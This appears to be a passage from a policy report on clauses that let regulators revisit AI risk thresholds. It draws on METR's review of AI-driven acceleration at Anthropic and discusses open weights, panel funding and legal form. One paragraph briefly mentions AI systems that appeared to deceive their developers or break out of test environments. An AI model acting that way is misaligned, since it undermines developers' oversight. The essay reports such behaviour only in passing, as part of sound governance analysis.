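In autumn 2026 one AI threshold nearly went through the whole sequence. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had doubled the rate of AI progress, its threshold for automated research, and invited METR to check. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff, and published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

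METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that the company's threshold appeared to have been crossed already. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

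Whether she is right depends on choices that a trigger would have settled beforehand. The central estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but if the confidence interval is read as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2, which a cautious rule would probably count as a breach. The figure also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic document had given 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

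Substantial safeguards depend on the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. The episode also shows that outsiders can complete a detailed study of a developer in less time than the illustrative clause gives its panel.

### No licence to reopen

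In principle, the NRC's clause worked because every reactor has a licence whose conditions the agency can change. AI developers have nothing similar to reopen, but some proposals would create it. Abaluck wants developers to obtain authorisation for training runs and releases above set levels of forecast risk, and Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the US aviation regulator's, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

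A reopening clause does not require a licence, though. Most leading models run on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer continues to decide whether to offer them and with what safeguards. A law can attach conditions to that continuing service even if no regulator approved the model at the start. Decisions about AI are easier to reopen than decisions about a reactor, because a developer can add identity checks or a stricter filter in weeks, while a nuclear plant that has sold a pump may need years to replace it. The clause can also apply to the developer's internal use and to models still in training.

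### Weights that cannot come back

None of this helps once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy them, and Google notes in its safety policy that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards. If the panel later finds more risk than expected, the regulator can stop companies from hosting the model but cannot retrieve the copies, so it has to turn to defence, for example by helping likely victims secure their networks.

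This objection is correct, and the answer is to treat irreversible permissions differently from the start. Rosen wanted the NRC's numbers to last for the life of a plant because some changes to it could not be undone. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone either, so paragraph 9 allows a quarter as much expected damage from models with published weights as from those that developers host. It also makes developers wait for the panel's findings before publishing any but weak models. If the panel finds more risk, developers can publish models that score up to 10 per cent, and if it finds less, up to 20 per cent.

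The wait does harm, especially to researchers and small firms that depend on free models. O'Keefe and Frazier mention a proposal for a similar six-month delay and point out that automation cannot reduce the burden of a fixed waiting period. Twelve weeks is easier to justify than six months, but only if the panel keeps to its deadline. The clause also can't bind a developer in another country. If foreign models of the same strength are already available to download, the restriction achieves little, and the panel should account for that in its estimates.

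### Who pays for the study and picks the experts

A company that commissions a study of its own product can choose friendly experts, define the question narrowly or keep postponing the work. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR, and 80,000 Hours reports that it shared far more than METR had expected. But Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information, and according to Infobae, METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up, which is a legitimate worry, particularly in a report about dangerous acceleration. Still, without that evidence, the public has to rely on METR's word.

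In the illustrative clause, the Authority chooses the panel. Developers could pay for it through a yearly fee that does not depend on the result, and they could nominate some of the experts. The fee would be small, given that one of SaferAI's panels cost about $10,000. The panel and the Authority could see all the confidential evidence, while the public sees the estimates and any reasoning that does not reveal secrets.

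Finding an independent body is harder than funding one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government must provide independent checks at first, because no market of private assessors exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law covers overriding state laws in much more detail than how to define thresholds or who would assess models. A new authority would also have to recruit from a small field in which many experts have worked for the developers. It can publish their interests and limit how many come from any one company, but some conflicts of interest would remain.

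### A cautious number that never goes away

Interim values often stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, and an overly strict threshold causes more trouble for AI than for nuclear plant pipes. As models improve, a fixed threshold covers more of them every month, and one that originally covered a single dangerous model could end up covering nearly every product on sale. Defences may also improve, so that a model scoring 30 per cent does less damage in 2028 than it would have in 2026.

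The yearly panel is the main protection, because it estimates the damage under current conditions instead of assuming the old estimate still holds. The duty to publish reasons gives developers something to challenge, but the regulator could still find an excuse to leave the threshold alone every year. A stronger version of paragraph 7 would raise the threshold automatically after two successive panels put the damage below $100 million. That would be reasonable for hosted models, because the next panel could reverse the increase.

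The opposite complaint is that people ignore conditions set in advance once they are met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that appears to deceive its developers or breaks out of a simple test environment. Systems have since done such things, and development has continued. The comparison is a little unfair, because it picks the conditions with hindsight and some are so loose that harmless systems would meet them. For example, "some degree of agentic capabilities" could describe a program that books a restaurant. But the concern about drifting standards is a good one, and it is a reason to write the number down before anyone has a product to defend.

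### The effect on investment

Investors dislike rules that can tighten after they have spent their money. O'Keefe and Frazier cite nuclear power as a warning, attributing much of the rise in its cost to increasing and changing safety rules. They report that quality requirements add an estimated 23 per cent to the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 per cent to the cost of steel.

A reopening clause limits the risk to developers by specifying in advance what can change. Suppose a model earns $500 million a year and the enhanced safeguards would cost 5 per cent of that, or $25 million. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the panel lowers the threshold far enough to cover the model, the expected cost is $5 million, or 1 per cent of revenue. The period at risk is also short because a new model often replaces an old one within a year, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant may need fifteen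 years to recover the cost of a change.

The calculation looks worse for a developer that planned to publish its weights, or whose customers would leave if they had to prove their identity. It also doesn't help a small firm that cannot afford the tests. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of the work of testing and reporting, which would help small firms most. They suggest delaying a rule until this happens. That delay could apply only to small firms, while the clause binds the largest developers from the start.

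A reopening clause with known steps is easier for developers to plan for than rules rewritten after an incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused work and began rewriting its rules, and no one knew in advance what the new ones would require.

### Company policy, code of practice or statute

The same clause would work very differently in each of the three places where a government or company could put it.

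| | Who can change it | What happens if a developer ignores it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Public criticism, and possibly a fine if the policy is part of a legal framework | The company can rewrite it before the result arrives |
| Code of practice | The body that maintains the code, usually after consulting developers | The developer loses an easy way of showing that it complies with the law | Developers can decline to sign |
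| Statute | The legislature, or a regulator within limits the legislature sets | Fines and orders | Slow to pass and slow to correct |

A company could adopt the clause within weeks and would learn which parts fail in practice. It could also partly fix its own incentive problem by giving the decision to an outside body and promising not to change the clause while a panel is at work. Few companies have the internal oversight to keep such a promise. Seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors in their safety policies. The same researchers point out that a stated limit on acceptable risk at least makes any weakening visible. The $200 million figure in the illustrative clause would do this even in a voluntary policy.

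A code of practice suits the technical parts of the clause. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the EU's code requires developers to give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks, and to any update within five business days. That would let a regulator see quickly if a company had changed a threshold just before a panel reported. The code could also set the same tests and aggregation rule for all developers, so that they could not each choose the ones that suited them.

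Only a statute can bind an unwilling developer or guarantee that a late study has consequences for everyone. The Federation of American Scientists describes voluntary rules as quick to create but short-lived, and laws as lasting but expensive and inflexible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that governments can readily update, because the technology changes fast.

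A legislature can get most of the durability of a statute and the flexibility of a schedule by dividing the clause between them. The duty to commission a panel, the deadlines, the default and the name of the authority belong in the statute, because someone will want to drop them when a result is late or unwelcome. The test, the scores and the dollar amounts belong in a schedule that the authority can update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this kind of power, citing the EU's AI Act as an example, and suggests using capability tests to decide when a computing threshold should change.

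The authority should not be able to update the schedule between appointing a panel and receiving its report, or it could move the trigger once it had some idea of the answers. The public would comment on the formula when the authority adopts it, and developers could later challenge the arithmetic but not the formula. If the authority instead had to consult on a new regulation every time the threshold moved, the two weeks in paragraph 5 would be unrealistic, and the panel's estimates might need replacing by the time the consultation ended.
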